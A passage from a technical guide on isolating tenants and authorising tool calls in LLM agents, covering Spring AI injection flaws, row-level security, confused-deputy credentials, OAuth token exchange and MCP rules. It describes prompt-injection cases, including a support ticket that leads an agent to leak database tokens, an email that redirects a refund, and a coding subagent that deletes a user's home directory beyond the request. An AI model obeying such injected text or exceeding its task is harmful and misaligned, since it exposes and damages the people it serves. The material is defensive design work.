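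Keys had already caused a worse flaw in `SimpleVectorStore`, which keeps documents in memory. Spring's *SpEL Injection via Unescaped Filter Key in SimpleVectorStore* (2026) warns that an attacker who controlled a key could run their own code on the server. *SpEL injection in Spring AI explained*, by the security company Cantina, reports that the converter escaped values but inserted keys unchanged, even though a quoted key could contain almost any character. The developers replaced the converter with code that reads the filter object directly and looks up the key in the document's metadata, so an attacker has no text to break out of. Cantina argues that removing the text is stronger than escaping it, and Tenable's finding supports this. A store in a separate database still has to send a query, so the nearest equivalent there is to bind each value as a parameter.

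In May, Spring's *CVE-2026-41705* (2026) reported the same kind of flaw in deletions from Milvus, this time through document identifiers. An auditor can compare an application's Spring AI version with these:

| Flaw | Date in 2026 | Unescaped input | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-22729 (PostgreSQL, Oracle) | 17 March | Values | 1.0.4, 1.1.3 |
| CVE-2026-22730 (MariaDB) | 17 March | Values | 1.0.4, 1.1.3 |
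| CVE-2026-22738 (`SimpleVectorStore`) | 26 March | Keys | 1.0.5, 1.1.4 |
| CVE-2026-40967 (several stores) | 27 April | Keys and values | 1.0.6, 1.1.5 |
| CVE-2026-41705 (Milvus) | 8 May | Document identifiers | 1.0.7, 1.1.6 |

Upgrading doesn't help an application that takes the tenant from the request. Tenable's demonstration program reads the tenant from the web address, so even with perfect escaping a user could type in another company's name.

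### Where to enforce isolation

A developer can put the tenant condition in each search call, in a wrapper around the store, in the layout of the store, or in the database's own access rules. All of these rely on the application to supply the right tenant ID, so none of them can correct a wrong ID taken from the request body.

| Place | What a forgetful developer can still break | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
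| Filter in each search call | Any call, by leaving the filter out | Review of every call |
| Wrapper that requires a tenant | Code that uses the underlying store directly | A small class |
| Namespace or index per tenant | The choice of namespace | Memory for each index |
| Row-level security | The database role, the tenant setting, or a new table | Slower searches for small tenants |

When each call has to apply its own tenant filter, one function that lacks the filter leaves every search through it unprotected. Budigi and Sirigiri report leak rates of 0.2% and 0% from a simulation but not the bug rate they assumed, so their results can't show how often this happens.

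**A wrapper.** A developer can make the tenant impossible to omit by allowing access to the store only through an object that already holds one:

```python
class TenantStore:
    def __init__(self, store, tenant):
        if not tenant:
            raise ValueError("a tenant is required")
        self._store, self._tenant = store, tenant

    def search(self, query, top_k=5, category=None):
        where = {} if category is None else {"category": category}
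        where["tenant"] = self._tenant
        return self._store.search(query, top_k=top_k, where=where)
```

The application creates `TenantStore(store, caller.tenant)` once per request and passes it to the rest of the code. Its `search` method accepts a category but not an arbitrary filter, so a request can't replace the tenant condition. The wrapper needs no extra storage and adds almost no time. But a developer can still import the original `store`, or add a method to the wrapper and forget the tenant condition. The underscore in `_store` is only a convention in Python, so this design also needs a rule that no other module may import the store. An auditor then has one class to read closely and one import to search for.

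Some vector stores can hold each tenant's passages separately, so that a search with a missing or faulty category still covers only one tenant's data. Pinecone's *Implement multitenancy* guide recommends one *namespace* (a named section of an index) per tenant, and every read or write targets exactly one namespace. Weaviate's *Multi-tenancy operations* guide describes a separate *shard* (a self-contained part of the store) for each tenant, whose data other tenants can't see.

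The developer can still open the wrong namespace. If the code names each namespace after the company, two customers called Acme would share one, so a permanent identifier is safer. Weaviate leaves multi-tenancy off by default, so a developer who forgets to switch it on gets an ordinary shared collection. Giving each company its own namespace also doesn't separate one employee's data from another's.

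Most of the extra memory reported for separate indexes comes from shared documents. In *Curator*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that an index per tenant was on average 37.2 times faster than filtering a shared index and used 10.1 times as much memory. Each vector in their image dataset was visible to about ten tenants, so separate indexes stored about ten copies of it. Acme and Birch share no documents, so their separate indexes would store each passage once.

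*Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) offers a simple way to express the benefit. For an index and a role (a group of users with the same permissions), its inflation factor is

λ = (vectors in the index) / (vectors in the index that the role may see)

If a tenant owns 1% of a shared index, λ is 100, and most entries the search visits are useless to that tenant. If the tenant has its own index, λ is 1 and the search needs no filter.

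Each index still has a fixed overhead, however little it holds. In its 2023 conference talk *Multi Tenancy requires a paradigm shift*, Weaviate reported that 5,000 shards took 28 gigabytes, or about 5.6 megabytes each. At that rate, a million tenants would need 5.6 terabytes. Weaviate gave these figures to explain why it was building its multi-tenancy feature, so they describe the older design. Even that overhead would be manageable for a product with a few hundred business customers.

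### Row-level security in PostgreSQL

Row-level security attaches the tenant condition to the table itself:

```sql
ALTER TABLE documents ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
ALTER TABLE documents FORCE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY tenant_only ON documents
    USING (tenant_id = current_setting('app.tenant'));
```

The application stores the caller's tenant in a database setting, here called `app.tenant`, and a PostgreSQL row security policy compares each row's owner with it. Queries then return only the caller's rows, even if a developer leaves the tenant out of a `WHERE` clause. The policy also blocks attempts to add a document under another tenant's name. According to PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies*, a table with row security enabled but no policy shows no rows. A table without row security enabled shows all its rows, however, so a developer who adds a table for conversation memory has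 to remember to enable it.

PostgreSQL normally doesn't apply row policies to a table's owner, which is the database account that created the table. Many applications create their tables and run their queries through the same account, so the first and third lines of the example alone would have no effect on their searches. The second line, `FORCE ROW LEVEL SECURITY`, makes the owner subject to the policies. Superusers and accounts with the `BYPASSRLS` attribute still bypass them, and the owner can switch row security off again. The application should therefore connect through an ordinary account that doesn't own the tables, and any test of the policy should use that account.

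Two policies on one table can also recreate the misplaced `OR`. PostgreSQL joins policies with `OR` by default, so a second policy that lets support staff read recent documents widens access instead of narrowing it. A policy declared `RESTRICTIVE` joins the others with `AND`. Uniqueness checks bypass row security, so if file names must be unique across the whole table, a Birch clerk whose upload fails learns that another tenant has a file of that name.

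The tenant setting can also outlast the request that set it. Opening a database connection is slow, so applications keep a pool of open connections and reuse them across requests. According to PostgreSQL's *SET* reference, a value assigned with plain `SET` lasts until the connection's session ends. Suppose a request from Acme runs `SET app.tenant = 'acme'`, finishes, and returns its connection to the pool. The next request on that connection comes from Birch, through a function whose developer forgot to set the tenant. The tenant is still set to Acme, so the Birch clerk receives Acme's documents. Ordinary tests would rarely reveal this fault because it appears only when requests arrive in this order.

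In transaction pooling mode, PgBouncer, a widely used connection pooler, can hand a connection to another client after every transaction. PgBouncer's *Features* page lists `SET` as unsupported in this mode. Version 1.26.0, released in September 2026, keeps some settings separate for each client, but only those whose values PostgreSQL reports to its clients. According to a copy of the newer documentation hosted by Pigsty, a PostgreSQL distribution, PgBouncer doesn't track later `SET` changes to any other parameter. That includes custom settings such as `app.tenant`, so one client's tenant setting can still carry over to another client after an upgrade.

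The repair is to limit the setting to a single transaction:

```sql
BEGIN;
SELECT set_config('app.tenant', %(tenant)s, true);   -- true: this transaction only
SELECT content FROM documents
ORDER BY embedding <=> %(query_vector)s LIMIT 5;
COMMIT;
```

`SET LOCAL` does the same, but outside a transaction it has no effect and only produces a warning. If all the code uses the transaction-only form, a function that doesn't set the tenant gets an error or no rows, as long as no document has an empty owner label. Auditors should search the rest of the application for plain `SET`, because a single use brings the leak back when its value takes effect again after each transaction ends.

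Row-level security can also slow searches down, because the vector index still returns passages from every tenant and PostgreSQL then discards the forbidden ones. *HoneyBee* (Zhong, Lentz and colleagues, 2025) measured this in PostgreSQL with a million rows of Wikipedia text, 1,000 simulated users and 100 roles. Row-level security used the least storage and was the slowest method. A separate index for each role was faster but took 3.5 to 7 times the storage, because roles shared documents. The paper's own compromise groups roles into overlapping indexes. When the average user could read 3.6% of the documents, it was up to six times faster than row-level security and took 1.4 times the storage. When the average user could read 28.5%, row-level security was almost as fast as an index per role. A product with a few large tenants would therefore slow down little, while one with thousands of small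 tenants might need a separate index or partition for each.

For Acme and Birch, combining the wrapper with row-level security seems the best choice, because the two fail for different reasons. If a developer bypasses the wrapper, the row-level security policy still limits the rows. If a connection still has Acme's tenant setting during a Birch request, the wrapper filters for Birch's rows while the policy allows only Acme's, so the search returns nothing.

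## Whose permissions does a tool call use?

The repaired search runs on behalf of a particular clerk, but `issue_refund` still uses `PAYMENT_KEY`, which covers both tenants' orders. The payments service receives the same key whether the refund request came from an Acme manager, a Birch trainee, or a stranger who hid it in an email that the model read.

### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

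*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers who used its compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the staff gave it permission to write any file there. The same directory held the billing records. When one customer named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records because the compiler had permission to write there.

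Hardy traces the accident to the compiler having two sources of authority, the customer who ran it and its own permission over the directory, with no way to indicate which it was using for a given file. The obvious patches work badly, because blocking writes to every file in the directory would stop people with a good reason to write there, and a list of forbidden files would need an update whenever someone added a sensitive one. The compiler's code had been correct until the staff widened its permissions.

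In the assistant, the order number corresponds to the file name, `PAYMENT_KEY` to the compiler's permission, and a Birch order to the billing file. An agent is easier to mislead than the compiler was, because someone other than the person running the program can supply the name. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) therefore predicts that AI agents will produce far more confused deputies.

Tymshare first added a system call that let the compiler choose which of its two authorities to use. An attempt to open the billing file with the customer's authority would then correctly fail. In an agent, a *caller-scoped credential*, a key or token that permits only what the caller may do, has the same effect. Hardy came to prefer *capabilities*, references that both identify a resource and permit its use, because some programs needed more than two authorities. The repaired search is slightly closer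 to using capabilities, because the loop receives a search function already bound to the caller.

### One key for every caller

```python
# Created at start-up, same authority for everyone: wrong
payments_api = PaymentsClient(key=os.environ["PAYMENT_KEY"])

def issue_refund(order_id, amount):
    return payments_api.refund(order_id, amount)

# Authority obtained for this caller: right
def issue_refund(caller, order_id, amount):
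    return PaymentsClient(token=payment_token(caller)).refund(order_id, amount)
```

An auditor can find the first version by searching for clients created outside any function and checking whether the tool functions that use them receive the caller's identity. Sharing a connection created at start-up is safe if each request carries its own credential. The assistant's `llm = OpenAI()` is also a global client, but its key doesn't give access to either company's orders.

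The database version is harder to spot:

```python
db = connect(os.environ["ADMIN_DATABASE_URL"])    # this role ignores row policies
db = connect(os.environ["APP_DATABASE_URL"])      # row policies apply to this role
```

The variable names are only a hint. In PostgreSQL, an auditor can run this query over the connection that the agent uses:

```sql
SELECT rolname, rolsuper, rolbypassrls
FROM pg_roles WHERE rolname = current_user;
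```

If either of the last two columns is true, row-level security has no effect on the agent. On Supabase, a hosting platform for PostgreSQL, the role to look for is `service_role`.

In 2025, the security company General Analysis demonstrated an attack on an agent with that role, which Willison (2025) describes in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*. A developer asks Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, to list the latest support tickets. The agent reads them through Supabase's MCP server as `service_role`. One ticket, written by an attacker, contains instructions for the agent to read the `integration_tokens` table and add its contents to the ticket as a new message, where the attacker can read them. Oso's *Why LLM Authorization is Hard* reproduces the ticket's text.

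General Analysis showed that this route works in a test database. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) likewise describes a constructed scenario that used the default MCP server. The demonstration is not evidence that any customer lost data this way, and a single scenario can't show how often a model would follow the instructions in such a ticket.

Oso suggests that the agent could have avoided the leak by taking on its user's permissions. That probably wouldn't have helped here, because the user was a developer, who may well have had the right to read the whole database. Oso's fuller rule handles the case better:

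effective permissions = A ∩ U ∩ T

where A is what the agent may do, U what the user may do, and T what the task requires. In the demonstration, A covered every table and U may have done so too. Only T, reading support tickets, excludes `integration_tokens`. Oso concedes that T is the hardest part to enforce, because the application has to work out the task from ordinary language. A product with a few fixed tools can avoid this difficulty by giving its ticket tool a database role that can read only the tickets table. For an Acme clerk asking for a refund, U already excludes Birch's orders.

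Supabase now recommends setting both `read_only` and `project_ref` on its MCP server. Without `project_ref`, the server can reach every project in the account. The read-only setting would have stopped the agent from writing the stolen tokens into the ticket, but not from reading them, so an agent that could also send email or fetch web pages might still leak them. On Hacker News, a Supabase engineer described plans for finer permissions on each token and acknowledged that software for detecting prompt injection is imperfect.

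### An identity that the model supplies

```python
# The model's output names the user: wrong
def list_orders(user_id): ...
TOOLS = [schema("list_orders", user_id="string")]

# Server code supplies the caller: right
def list_orders(caller): ...
TOOLS = [schema("list_orders")]
functions["list_orders"] = partial(list_orders, caller)
```

Developers often produce the first version by turning an existing function into a tool and copying its arguments into the schema. It passes ordinary tests if the system prompt contains the right identifier and the model copies it. But text in the prompt can change whose orders the clerk receives, as with a `tenant` argument on the search tool.

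An auditor can search the tool schemas for arguments such as `user_id`, `username`, `account`, `tenant` and `role`. Some are legitimate, since a support clerk has to specify which customer needs help. An argument may identify the target of an action, but it must not determine whose authority the action uses. If `list_orders` took a customer's identifier as well as `caller`, it could check that the caller is allowed to see that customer's orders.

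The way the code binds the caller also matters:

```python
partial(list_orders, caller)               # an extra "caller" argument causes an error
partial(list_orders, user_id=caller.id)    # an extra "user_id" replaces the caller
```

In Python, a named argument in a call overrides the same named argument in `partial`. If a developer removes `user_id` from the schema and binds it by name, a `user_id` in the model's output will still replace the bound value unless the provider or the application enforces the schema. The assistant passes `caller` by position, so supplying the same argument by name raises an error.

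### A token for one caller and one service

When a separate service carries out the action, it also needs evidence of who the caller is. Applications commonly provide this with OAuth, a family of standards in which an *authorisation server* issues *access tokens* that a client presents to a service. The easiest way to pass on the caller's identity is to forward the token that the caller sent:

```python
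# Caller's token forwarded unchanged: wrong
requests.post(PAYMENTS_URL, json=refund,
              headers={"Authorization": request.headers["Authorization"]})
```

Forwarding the clerk's token identifies the clerk to the payments service, which a shared key does not. But the token was issued for use with the assistant, so if the payments service were compromised, or wrote the token to a log, an attacker could send it back to the assistant and act as the clerk there. For forwarding to work, the payments service also has to accept tokens meant for other services, so a token stolen from one of those may also give access to the payments service.

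A token can carry three restrictions against this. Its *audience* names the service that should accept it, its *scope* lists the kinds of action it permits, and its expiry time limits how long it works. Token exchange, which the Internet Engineering Task Force standardised as RFC 8693 in 2020, lets the assistant trade the clerk's token for one with the right restrictions:

```python
ACCESS = "urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token"

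def payment_token(caller):
    reply = login_server.post("/token", data={
        "grant_type": "urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange",
        "subject_token": caller.token,       # whose rights to use
        "subject_token_type": ACCESS,
        "actor_token": assistant_token(),    # who is using them
        "actor_token_type": ACCESS,
        "audience": "payments-api",          # where the new token works
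        "scope": "refunds:create"})          # what it permits
    reply.raise_for_status()
    return reply.json()["access_token"]
```

The authorisation server verifies both tokens and applies its own policy on whether the assistant may act for this clerk at the payments service. If so, it issues a token with contents like these:

```json
{
  "sub": "clerk-17",
  "tenant": "acme",
  "act": {"sub": "support-assistant"},
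  "aud": "payments-api",
  "scope": "refunds:create",
  "iat": 1796472000,
  "exp": 1796472300
}
```

The *subject* (`sub`) is the clerk, and the *actor* (`act`) is the assistant. Without the actor, the payments service might be unable to distinguish the assistant's requests from the clerk's own. RFC 8693 uses "impersonation" for leaving out the actor and "delegation" for including both identities. Delegation makes logs more useful to investigators because they can show which requests the assistant made.

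The last two numbers are times in seconds, so this token lasts five minutes. A short lifetime limits the damage if someone steals the token, but it doesn't stop prompt injection, which can make the assistant misuse the token while it is still valid. RFC 8693 leaves the policy to the authorisation server, which could return a token with broad scope and a long lifetime, so an auditor should decode an issued token rather than rely on the request.

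The repair in the assistant is short:

```python
def issue_refund(caller, order_id, amount):
    return payments.refund(order_id, amount, payment_token(caller))

# In answer(), another entry in functions:
                 "issue_refund": partial(issue_refund, caller)
```

The developer can then delete `PAYMENT_KEY`, provided that the payments service accepts tokens from the application's authorisation server and compares each order's owner with the token's `tenant`. As Oso points out, a scope permits a kind of action, such as deleting expenses, without specifying which expenses. If the payments service checks only for `refunds:create`, an Acme clerk's token will still refund a Birch order despite the exchange. The exchange also leaves the refund amount unchecked, because it determines whose permissions a call uses, not whether that particular call is acceptable.

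### What MCP requires and forbids

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the July 2026 revision, makes authorisation optional, so an MCP server can follow the protocol and still accept requests from anyone who can reach it. If a server supports authorisation over HTTP, the specification requires the client to send a token with every request. The server must verify that the token was issued for it and "MUST NOT accept or transit any other tokens". It must respond to an invalid or expired token with an error.

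Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a server that calls another service to use a separate token issued by that service's authorisation server, and forbids it from passing through the token it received from the client. The specification doesn't prescribe token exchange as the way to get the separate token. If another company runs the second service, the user may have to log in there and give consent.

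In Python, an auditor might see the audience check like this:

```python
# Accepts tokens meant for other services: wrong
jwt.decode(token, key, algorithms=["RS256"], options={"verify_aud": False})

# Accepts only tokens meant for this server: right
jwt.decode(token, key, algorithms=["RS256"], audience=THIS_SERVER)
```

WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login software, reports that developers still widely omit audience validation, though it gives no figures. Glama's *ADR-005*, a design record for one MCP server, describes a decision to correct this fault by removing token passthrough and replacing two non-compliant token checkers with one. Some failures begin at the authorisation server. An MCP client has to name the intended server in a `resource` parameter, but Zuplo notes that some login providers ignore it and issue a token for a different audience. The MCP server then rejects a legitimate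 user, and a developer under pressure may switch off the audience check.

A server can obey the ban on passthrough and still be a confused deputy. For example, it might verify the clerk's token correctly, then call the payment company with one key that covers both tenants. The ban may make this design more likely, because a shared key is the easiest replacement for a forwarded token. An auditor therefore has to trace the caller's identity past the token check to the outgoing request.

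MCP servers that run as local programs get their credentials from the environment instead. That suits a developer's own laptop, where the credentials belong to the only user. If a hosted product starts such a server once and sends every customer's requests through it, all customers' tool calls use the same credentials from the server's environment variables.

Permissions can also grow during use. When a token's scope is too narrow, the server can reply with the scopes it requires, and the client requests those along with the ones it had already requested. This saves users from repeated approvals, but an assistant that once needed permission to delete files may keep it for later, unrelated tasks.

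The MCP documents also use "confused deputy" for a more specific attack on proxy servers that use one fixed identity with an outside service on behalf of many clients. According to Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, a malicious client can combine that identity with a cookie recording a user's earlier consent to obtain an authorisation code without asking the user again. The specification therefore requires such proxies to get the user's consent for each dynamically registered client.

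### Work that runs later or in another agent

```python
# The caller disappears: wrong
queue.add("refund_report", question)
research_agent.run(task)

# The caller goes with the work: right
queue.add("refund_report", question, caller_id=caller.id, tenant=caller.tenant)
research_agent.run(task, caller=caller)
```

In the first version, the background worker and the second agent receive only text, so they have to use their own credentials. These often give broad access, because one worker handles every customer's jobs. Adding "You are acting for clerk 17 at Acme" to the second agent's prompt doesn't help, since its tools can't verify that sentence. Server code has to pass the caller's identity to the tools as a separate value.

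When a job starts, the worker should look up the caller again and check that the person still works for that tenant and still has the necessary rights. The queue shouldn't contain the caller's access token, because the token will probably have expired by then and anyone who can read the queue could steal it. Anyone who can write to the queue can choose `caller_id`, so only trusted server code should have write access.

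A recurring job also needs a rule about whose permissions apply. Oso gives the example of Melody, who asks a chatbot to archive expense reports on the 15th of every month. If Melody may archive reports only during a shift, the company has to decide whether Melody must be on shift when making the request or when the job runs. A developer could give a fixed script a service account that can only view and archive the previous month's closed reports. But when a user defines the job in a prompt, the developer doesn't know in advance which permissions it will need.

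When one agent delegates to another, token exchange can record the whole chain of delegation by nesting one `act` field inside another. RFC 8693 allows access decisions to depend on the subject and the current actor, but not on earlier actors, which are recorded for information only. The authorisation server should give the second agent no wider scope than the first had, since otherwise the first agent could gain permissions by delegating.

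### When a shared account is legitimate

Some work has no individual caller. A nightly job that rebuilds the search index must read both Acme's and Birch's documents, and can use its own account with narrow permissions. The MCP specification allows for clients that act on their own behalf. Model Context Protocol (2025), an earlier revision, describes a form of authorisation for cases with "No need to impersonate the end user". An application may also have to use a shared key because an outside company issues only one.

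The application must then do the check that the key can't:

```python
def issue_refund(caller, order_id, amount):
    order = orders.get(order_id, where={"tenant": caller.tenant})
    if order is None or not caller.may("refund", order):
        raise PermissionError("caller may not refund this order")
    return payments.refund(order.id, amount, PAYMENT_KEY)
```

The refund uses `order.id` from the record the code has just checked. AI Village's *Meta AI Agent Account Takeover* warns of code that checks one identifier, such as a username, and then acts on another, such as an account number. An auditor should also confirm that the key permits only refunds and that no other function uses it without the same check.

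Account recovery needs a shared account because someone who has lost a password can't log in, so the application has no verified caller whose permissions it could use. It has to act with its own authority, and the security of the recovery depends on how it checks that the requester owns the account being recovered.

In 2026, that check failed in Meta's AI-assisted recovery tool for Instagram. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video in which an attacker, connecting from near the target's usual location, asked the support assistant to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent a code to that address, which let the attacker reset the password. Willison (2026), in *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, comments that this hardly counts as prompt injection, since the attacker only had to ask and the system had the power to comply.

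Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, confirms that the system didn't check whether the email address the requester gave matched the one on the account, because of a bug in "a separate code path". The system therefore sent password reset links to unrelated addresses, and attackers could log in to accounts that lacked two-factor authentication. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) list 20,225 people affected, and date the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May. *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) cites internal documents that put the number of affected accounts at about 34,000, of which 20,000 were breached. Meta's letter describes its count for Nebraska as an upper bound, because some of the logins may have been by the accounts' owners.

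Meta says the tool "functioned as intended" and that the AI agent was not at fault. This is consistent with a confused deputy, since the missing comparison belonged in ordinary code. Meta hasn't published that code, so outsiders can't tell which component had the authority to reset passwords or where the check should have run. AI Village's sample code, in which a tool changes whatever account is named in the message, is a reconstruction. It follows the attackers' version of events, in which the assistant linked a new address, whereas Meta's letter mentions only a reset link sent to the wrong address.

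The simplest safe design removes the email address from the tool's arguments:

```python
def send_reset_link(username):
    account = accounts.get(username)
    if account and recovery_limit.allows(account.id):
        mail.send_reset_link(account.verified_email)
    return "If the account exists, its owner will receive a link."
```

Anyone can still request a link, but it goes only to the owner's existing address. Without the limit on requests, as AI Village warns, an attacker could flood the owner with genuine security emails and then send a fake one. People who have also lost access to their email need to prove their identity in some other way, and ordinary code has to verify that proof before the tool changes the address.

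## Who decides whether a particular tool call is allowed?

The clerk's token now stops an Acme clerk from refunding a Birch order, but it doesn't stop a wrong refund within Acme. Suppose a customer emails to say that order 1182, a $40 lamp, never arrived. A hidden line in the email changes the model's output, which then contains this call:

```json
{"name": "issue_refund", "arguments": {"order_id": "1190", "amount": 480}}
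```

Order 1190 belongs to an accomplice, so the money would go to the accomplice's account. A program could make three checks before running the call:

```python
if call.name not in functions:                    # does the tool exist?
    raise LookupError(call.name)
args = RefundArgs(**json.loads(call.arguments))   # are the types right?
authorise(caller, call.name, args)                # may this caller do this?
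```

`RefundArgs` stands for a class that rejects arguments of the wrong type. The call reaches the last line because the tool exists, `"1190"` is a string and `480` is a number. Only an `authorise` function could block it, and the assistant doesn't have one.

*Capability gating* determines which tools an agent can see. *Per-call authorisation* checks, before a call runs, whether the caller is allowed to make it with those argument values. Removing `issue_refund` from the agent's tools would stop the theft, but it would also block legitimate refunds. A stricter schema could cap the refund amount, but it couldn't distinguish order 1182 from order 1190.

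### What three frameworks check by default

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) reports a June 2026 audit of the public source code of LangChain with its companion LangGraph, the agent framework LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which turns the payment company Stripe's operations into tools. Mellafe Zuvic examined whether deterministic code checks a call's actual argument values before the tool runs, and whether that code *fails closed*, meaning that it refuses the call if the check breaks or finds no matching rule.

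The table gives the exact versions, most of them as commits (recorded states of the source code), so anyone can read the same lines.

| Software | Version | What the default code does with a call |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain | `00ad96c` | Finds the name in `name_to_tool_map`, then calls `tool.run` with the model's input |
| LangGraph | `bdb323e` | `ToolNode` finds the name in `tools_by_name`, then invokes the tool |
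| LlamaIndex | v0.14.23, `520aa4e` | Finds the name in `tools_by_name`, then calls the tool with the model's arguments |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit | `0b4961f`, `f54c9e6` | Applies a fixed list of actions, then forwards the model's values to Stripe |

All of them controlled which tools an agent could use, and LangChain usually checked the arguments' types too. None had a fail-closed check on the arguments' values by default. In LangChain, a callback can record a call, but its return value doesn't block the call. In LlamaIndex, a person reviews a call only if the tool's author writes that step. The Stripe toolkit passed on the amount, customer and payment identifier unchanged from the model's output, subject to the API key's permissions.

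Mellafe Zuvic then gave LangChain a prepared tool call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain's normal dispatch ran it against a simulated payment system. This test shows how the framework handles a bad call, but not how often models produce one, which a companion benchmark of 27 models measured. When injected text presented a forbidden action as part of the user's task, 12 cheaper models attempted it 60% of the time on average, compared with 19% for 15 flagship models. One author wrote all the scenarios, so the gap between the groups is more informative than either figure.

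It is reasonable for the frameworks to leave this check to the developer. Mellafe Zuvic does not claim that any of them is vulnerable, tested no live service, and describes the arrangement as a documented design. LangChain's developers can't know that an Acme clerk may refund up to $100. Application developers can also add such a rule through the frameworks. Stripe's *Guardrails for money movement*, for example, shows a developer using a hook in Portia, another agent framework, to pause every refund for human approval. Still, a framework could refuse to run any tool that changes something until the developer supplies a rule, and none of the audited ones did. An auditor therefore has to look for the rule in the application's code.

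### What LangChain and Stripe offer now

LangChain has middleware that pauses a tool call until a person decides on it. According to LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* guide, a developer has to add it to the agent and list the tools it covers. Since version 1.3.3, a `when` function can read the arguments:

```python
def large_refund(request):
    return request.tool_call["args"]["amount"] > 100

HumanInTheLoopMiddleware(interrupt_on={"issue_refund": {
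    "allowed_decisions": ["approve", "reject"], "when": large_refund}})
```

The $480 refund would pause here. A $90 refund of order 1190 would run without review, because LangChain treats `False` as approval. A tool missing from `interrupt_on` never pauses either. So the default that Mellafe Zuvic criticised remains, though developers can now do more about it. To refuse a call outright, they can write their own middleware with `wrap_tool_call`, a hook that appears in LangChain's *HumanInTheLoopMiddleware* reference.

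The `when` function runs again after the reviewer answers, which can override a rejection. Suppose it pauses refunds only outside office hours. A refund pauses at 8:55, and a manager rejects it at 9:05. The function now returns `False`, so LangChain ignores the rejection and runs the refund. An auditor should check that the function depends only on the call itself.

The guide's examples also need care in production. One pauses file writes unless the path starts with `/workspace/`, so it would not pause a write to `/workspace/../config`, which is outside that directory.

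Stripe now documents a check that runs on its own servers, which the audit didn't cover. A developer can tag a restricted API key as belonging to an agent. According to Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals*, refunds made with such a key need a reviewer's approval by default, though the account's administrators can change or delete this rule. Rules can test the amount, who is asking and how many requests have arrived recently, and can block an action outright. This check works even if the framework forwards every tool call. But these conditions don't test whether order 1190 relates to the clerk's question, so the reviewer would have to notice if it didn't.

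An auditor can't tell from the source code alone whether the protection applies, because tagged keys otherwise work like any restricted key, according to Stripe's *API keys* page. The auditor has to look for the "Agent" badge in the Stripe account. Stripe scheduled its MCP server to stop accepting untagged keys in December 2026, but an application that calls Stripe's ordinary interface can still use them.

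That MCP server also shows why a rule based on a tool's name can be too coarse. According to Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* guide, refunds go through the general tool `stripe_api_write`, which also creates customers and updates invoices. When an agent uses a person's login, Stripe asks that person to confirm refunds but not all other writes.

### ScopeGate's five stages

Mellafe Zuvic proposes ScopeGate, ordinary code that receives a requested tool call and returns allow or deny. For example, its policy might list `issue_refund`, restrict `order_id` to 1182 and set a ceiling of $100. The policy might also require an *idempotency key*, a label that lets the payments service recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once.

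| Stage | Test | Order 1182, $40 | Order 1190, $480 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool scope | Does the policy list this tool? | Pass | Pass |
| Allowed values | Is the order in the permitted set? | Pass | Deny |
| Money ceiling | Is the amount a finite number from 0 to 100? | Pass | Not reached |
| Repeats | Did trusted code supply an idempotency key? | Pass | Not reached |
| Default refusal | Did every stage pass without an error? | Allow | Not reached |

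The ceiling was harder to write than it looks. An early version of ScopeGate let through NaN, the special value "not a number", because every size comparison with NaN is false:

```python
if amount > 100: raise PermissionError            # NaN and -50 pass: wrong
if not 0 < amount <= 100: raise PermissionError   # NaN and -50 fail: right
```

The assistant could make the same mistake, because Python's `json.loads` accepts `NaN` as a number. The `large_refund` function above also has this problem and would let a NaN refund run without a pause.

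A developer can follow the five stages and still leave gaps. The published pseudocode checks only the arguments that the policy names, so a `destination` argument added to the tool goes unchecked unless the developer also adds it to the policy. The ceiling limits the refund amount, not the cost of running the model, and it applies to each call separately, so five refunds of $100 can pass where one of $500 fails. The repeat stage requires a key but doesn't test whether it is new. If the application creates a fresh key for each call, a loop can refund the same order repeatedly.

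Mellafe Zuvic says that no part of the policy may come from a model's output, even indirectly. If a model could add order 1190 to the permitted set, the injected email that changed the tool call could also change the policy to allow it.

ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared bypass attempts and all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that adapted when refused, and it allowed all ten legitimate calls. The tool's author ran these small tests with simulated payments, so they mainly show that the code does what its rules specify.

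### When permission depends on what the user asked

An operator can list a merchant's payout account in advance, but not which order to refund, because that changes with every request. *MASDRIFT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2026 case in which a user asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to clean up one project directory, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. The task included deleting files, and only the user's request specified which ones.

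MasDrift is a set of 600 office tasks that test whether agents stay within such requests. In one, the user wants a batch of vendor payments checked and drafted, but nothing paid before approval. The tool that pays vendors is available throughout. Xu and colleagues tested a control in which a separate model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, then writes one rule per tool. Some of its rules for this task were:

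| Tool | Scope | When the user permits it |
|---|---|---|
| `run_anomaly_check` | This week's pending payments | Now |
| `draft_payment_authorization_batch` | The validated payments | Now |
| `issue_vendor_payment` | Payments in the prepared batch | After approval |
| `read_team_announcements` | Outside the task | Never |

When an agent proposes a call, a model compares its arguments with the scope and answers match (0), uncertain (1) or mismatch (2). The rule's timing has a level as well: now (0), after approval (1) or never (2). Code then takes the stricter of the two:

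verdict = max(scope level, timing level)

A verdict of 0 allows the call, 1 requires the user's confirmation, and 2 denies the call. Drafting the batch scores max(0, 0) = 0, so the code allows it. Paying a vendor from the same batch scores max(0, 1) = 1, so the user has to confirm. Paying a vendor outside the batch scores max(2, 1) = 2, so the code denies it.

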